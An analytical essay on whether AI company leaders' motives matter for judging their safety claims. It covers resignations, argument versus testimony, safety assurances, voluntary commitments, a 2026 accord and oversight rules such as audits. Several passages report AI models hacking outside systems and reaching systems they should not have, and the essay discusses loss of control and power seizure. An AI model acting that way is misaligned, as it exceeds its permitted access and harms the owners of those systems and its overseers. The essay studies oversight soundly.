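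Anthropic's spending was at least consistent with its speeches. The $40 million was a small sacrifice, less than half a day's revenue in the first half of 2026. The company lost far more in goodwill by opposing the administration. A leader motivated by concern would have spent the money, but so would one who wanted rules that favored Anthropic. Meta also paid for campaigns against state AI laws. This was consistent with Zuckerberg's speeches, since he had never asked for strict laws.

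### People who gave up shares to speak

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. He believed refusing could cost him about $2 million in shares, which by his account was most of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not take back shares that departing employees had already earned, and Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause allowing it. Kokotajlo had refused before he knew OpenAI would say this.

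Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic helped start the alarm of September 2026, probably gave up millions of dollars too, according to Alexander. Somebody who privately thought the danger was nonsense would not have given up that much money, as he and Kokotajlo did. Profit cannot explain their decisions, but status might explain part of them, since both became well known by leaving and Kokotajlo went on to found a nonprofit that warns about AI. However, neither could be sure in advance that anyone would listen.

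The founders' pledge seems a smaller sacrifice than these resignations. Kokotajlo put most of what he had at risk at once, while Anthropic's founders can still change their minds about the pledge and would be billionaires even if they kept it. If a leader fears AI as much as Kokotajlo does, it is fair to ask why that leader has not made a comparable sacrifice.

The leader can reply that leaving would be a poor use of his position. Umoh describes the choice using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice, in which a person who thinks an institution is going wrong can either leave it or stay and try to change it. A researcher who resigns loses little influence over the company and gains the freedom to speak. A chief executive already has the public's attention, and if he resigned, his replacement might care less about safety. He could therefore stay out of concern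 about safety, although a leader who wanted power would certainly stay too.

Umoh adds that the longer people take part in something they later call dangerous, the harder it becomes to tell principle from a wish to be forgiven. This is a reason for some caution about those who leave late, after their shares have become valuable, and about those who stay. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 over disagreements about how its leaders were running it, and the company he founded next made him far richer than he would have been as an employee. His departure showed that he was willing to break with colleagues he distrusted, but he has not yet had to show that he would walk away from Anthropic.

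## Whether motives matter for judging arguments and writing rules

Suppose Marta, the bridge builder, tells the council that the old bridge probably carries more than it safely can, because it dates from the days of carts and heavy trucks now cross it every day. She also says she has been underneath it and seen cracks in the piers. The council can check the point about trucks by finding the original plans and counting the traffic, and Marta's need for work makes no difference to the answer. But until somebody else goes underneath, the council has only her word for the cracks, so it matters whether she wants the contract and whether she can tell a dangerous crack from a harmless one.

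Her point about trucks is an argument, whose reasons listeners can examine for themselves, while her report of cracks is testimony, which they can accept only by relying on her. Rejecting an argument because of who makes it is a fallacy, usually called *ad hominem*, because whether the premises are true doesn't depend on who states them. But it is reasonable to doubt testimony because the speaker has something to gain, since the speaker's honesty is part of the evidence.

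### An argument from Amodei

Amodei's call for a slowdown was largely an argument. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, quotes him as wanting to pace AI's progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI is becoming more capable faster than people are learning to prevent the harm it could do.
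2. The danger grows for as long as that continues.
3. Slower progress would let prevention catch up, because researchers would use the extra time for it.
4. The harm this avoids outweighs the good that the delay would cost.

Saying that Amodei wants to protect Anthropic's lead gives no reason to doubt any of these steps. A better reply is that companies might spend the extra time on new products, in which case the third step fails. A critic could also challenge the fourth step by pointing out that Amodei himself expects AI to cure diseases, so people could die because of a delay.

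The first step is harder for outsiders to judge. They can try the models that companies release, but much of the evidence about how well AI now builds its own successors is inside the companies. This part of the argument depends on Amodei's testimony, which makes his interests relevant again. Many arguments from AI leaders have at least one premise like this, so a reader has to separate the premises outsiders can check from those that rest on the speaker's word before deciding how much the speaker's motives matter.

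Motives can also suggest what a speaker has left out. Anthropic would keep building and selling models under every step Amodei proposed, which is a good reason to look for remedies he did not mention, such as nationalization or stricter liability, but not to think his own would fail. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended Amodei's January essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. That is sensible when an author has a stake in the outcome, because anyone can assess a proposed law, while a warning may rest on things only the author has seen.

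### Testimony from Altman

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Altman said in late September 2026 that OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". If OpenAI announces that it is confident, outsiders will have little to examine. They will have to ask whether the company is being honest and whether it knows enough to be confident.

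That same day *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. By then, OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models. If the report is right, the executives may not have lied, because they may have sincerely thought the warnings were exaggerated. But in that case their confidence would still be a poor guide to safety.

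Limited knowledge is a problem at every company. Olson (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* that Amodei acknowledges researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. To see how much this matters, suppose that 20 out of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a company's tests never raise a false alarm but miss some of the dangerous models.

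| Company | Models it calls safe | How many of those are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, and its tests catch 80% of dangerous models | 84 | 4 (5%) |
| Honest, but its tests catch only 25% | 95 | 15 (16%) |
| Calls every model safe whatever the tests find | 100 | 20 (20%) |

A company that honestly reports the results of poor safety tests gives barely more information than one that says "safe" every time. The value of Altman's assurances therefore depends on the quality of OpenAI's tests as well as on his truthfulness, and people who argue only about his truthfulness neglect the tests.

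### Why motives might hardly matter

One essay on AI companies' role in governing themselves argues that the motives of company leaders make little difference. Only large technology companies and big investors can pay for frontier models, and they want a return. A company that held back for the world's sake would lose its funding and researchers to one that didn't. Any company still at the frontier must therefore act as if it wanted profit, whatever its founders want. The essay's main example is the attempt to remove Altman in 2023, when Microsoft could have taken most of OpenAI's staff and computing power within hours. It argues that people who attributed the outcome to Altman's character misjudged who held the power.

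If this is right, the public should treat AI companies as ordinary businesses, expect no more from their charters and safety policies than from any other firm's promises, and regard their policy staff as lobbyists. The essay even opposes turning the companies' safety policies into law, because legislators would start from a text the companies chose. The essay makes an exception for technical safety research, since customers also want models that are predictable and follow instructions.

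A company can also behave recklessly even when everyone in it is responsible. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so in purely financial terms the end of the world is no worse for them than bankruptcy. Suppose a company can either release a model now, with a 5% chance of killing everyone, or wait, with a 10% chance of going bankrupt. Releasing the model is the better financial choice, although almost nobody who works there would want to make it.

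The company could still end up taking it. Managers might split up the work so that few people see all the evidence of danger. A worried engineer might decide resigning would achieve nothing because the company would hire a replacement. Hundreds of engineers could reason the same way, even if they could stop the release by leaving together. When worried engineers do leave, the remaining staff are less worried on average. *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon had already moved from OpenAI to Anthropic when he quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

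This account shows how such a company could arise, but it does not show that OpenAI or Anthropic is one. It is also hard to test, because a company can favor compliant people without having a policy of doing so. One OpenAI employee has offered a more ordinary explanation for the lack of protest: most people at any large company have no strong views about where its products are leading, and leaders struggle to maintain any shared outlook in a company that roughly doubles in size every year.

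Competition explains a lot, but rivals under similar pressure have acted differently. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms while OpenAI signed a deal, and Anthropic and Brockman funded opposite sides of the fight over AI regulation. A defender of the essay could say that each company was seeking profit in its own way, with Anthropic appealing to customers who worry about AI. But if either choice can be profitable, something else must determine which one a company makes, and the leader's preferences are an obvious candidate.

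Investors also have less control over some leaders than the essay assumes. Musk and Zuckerberg hold most of the votes in their companies, and Sutskever has raised billions of dollars without a product.

### Why they might matter a great deal

Competition restrains a company only while it has close rivals, and how its leader behaves under that restraint is a poor guide to how he would behave without it. If the leading companies stay roughly level, as Cowen hopes, each leader's character will matter less. A leader whose company was a year ahead, with models that could widen the gap by improving themselves, could do much more of what he wanted.

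He might also be able to do things that nobody could undo. In January, Axios quoted Amodei's view that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". In June, he warned that AI's rapid progress could let people who had found a way around democratic oversight carry out "a surprise seizure of power", perhaps in secret. One of his reasons was that an automated army might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would refuse.

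The same reasoning applies to a company. OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 that they could not run the company without its staff, and a reckless chief executive would face the same difficulty today. If AI systems did most of the work, that executive would need fewer people to cooperate, and resignations would matter less.

Leaders' conduct so far is a poor guide to what they would do with that much freedom. A founder who has always consulted his investors may have done so because he needed their money, and another may have cut corners only to keep up with his rivals. Motives could therefore matter most in a situation that outsiders have never seen.

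### Who ends up in charge

People who badly want control may also be the most likely to get it. As an invented example, suppose 100 people could lead a frontier company and ten of them want control above all. If wanting it makes a person five times as likely to reach the top, there is a 36% chance that the leader is one of the ten. If the leader then has to survive a struggle with co-founders and directors, and the desire for control gives the same advantage again, the chance rises to 74%. A trait that is rare among candidates can therefore be common among winners. Sutskever seems to have had something similar in mind when he testified that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will probably be skilled with power.

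Selection can also produce overconfident leaders who have no special love of power. Ten well-meaning people might each estimate whether another AI company would do more good than harm. If it would in fact do slightly more harm, and their errors go in both directions, only those who overestimate the good will found a company. The founders will then be too optimistic as a group, even though each made an honest estimate.

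Other kinds of selection work against people who seek power. Talented researchers can choose where to work, and many prefer a leader they trust, so seeming careful helps a founder recruit. But a person who seeks power can learn to seem careful. Selection is a reason to be suspicious of leaders in general, but it adds no evidence about Altman or Amodei in particular. It is more useful to people who write rules, because they have to allow for future leaders.

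### Promises in 2023 and 2026

American governments have so far relied heavily on the companies' word. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) records their promise of internal and external "red-teaming", in which people attack a system to find its faults. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than any then available. O'Brien and Miller reported that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

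The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 goes further but leaves much the same gap. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The accord creates no legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start".

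In December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors may be hired before there are any standards to check. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

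Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, also criticizes the accord for letting the companies set the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could approve controls it had helped design, or agree to a narrow inspection whose findings customers would mistake for approval of the whole system.

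Desai runs a company that sells assessments of this kind, so she would probably gain from stricter requirements. But anyone can read the accord and see whether the definitions are missing, so her interest doesn't weaken that part of her case. Her interest matters more when she writes that her company has seen firsthand why independence matters, because readers have to take her word for that.

### Rules that do not depend on trust

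If a rule imposes the same duty on sincere and cynical leaders and lets someone else check the result, it works without anyone judging their motives.

| Arrangement | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | A clear breach that outsiders happen to see | Almost anything vague or private |
| Outside audit | Tests that the company never ran, and safeguards that don't work | Anything outside the agreed scope, and dangers that no test can yet find |
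| Incident reporting | Accidents and near misses, after they happen | Whatever the company fails to notice or hides |
| Whistleblower protection | Ignored warnings, and private reasons that contradict public ones | Whatever no employee knows about or objects to |
| A second person's consent to each release | A disagreement the leader could otherwise have kept quiet | Mistakes that both people make |

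Audits are most useful against false testimony. If a company says it has tested whether a model can help with biological weapons, an auditor with enough access can find out whether it did. But Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, so even a good auditor may not be able to say whether the model is safe. An audit also changes little if the company can ignore it. Amodei's June proposal is stronger than the accord on this point because it would make testing mandatory and let the government block a model that failed.

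When incident reporting is voluntary, a company that discloses bad news may look worse than one that keeps quiet. By September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed cases in which their models reached systems they should not have. The public can't tell whether the other three signatories had fewer accidents or said less about them. Compulsory reporting removes the disadvantage of being candid, and it would make the companies easier to compare as long as they faced a real risk of being caught if they hid something.

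Whistleblower protection is the only one of these rules that would regularly reveal what leaders say in private. It could bring out sooner warnings like those that OpenAI's executives reportedly brushed aside. Few people with something to report would risk as much money as Daniel Kokotajlo did to stay free to criticize OpenAI. Protection reduces that risk, but it cannot help if the people who would have objected have already left.

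Limiting one person's control prevents some bad decisions even when nobody detects a bad motive. But a "second key" of the kind Altman once proposed works only if the leader cannot choose or replace whoever holds it. The accord's board committees are to receive reports and make sure the company fixes problems, but at Meta they would belong to a board that Zuckerberg can outvote as a shareholder.

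Rules like these move some trust from companies to governments and auditors, whose motives can also be bad. A judge found in August that the Trump administration had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, and an administration with the power to block models could do so again. Amodei's proposal would limit that power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. It also calls for protection against political favoritism. He would let private evaluators, licensed and inspected by the government, do the testing instead of a single agency. That would make favoritism harder, but companies would look for the most lenient evaluator unless someone else chose for them.
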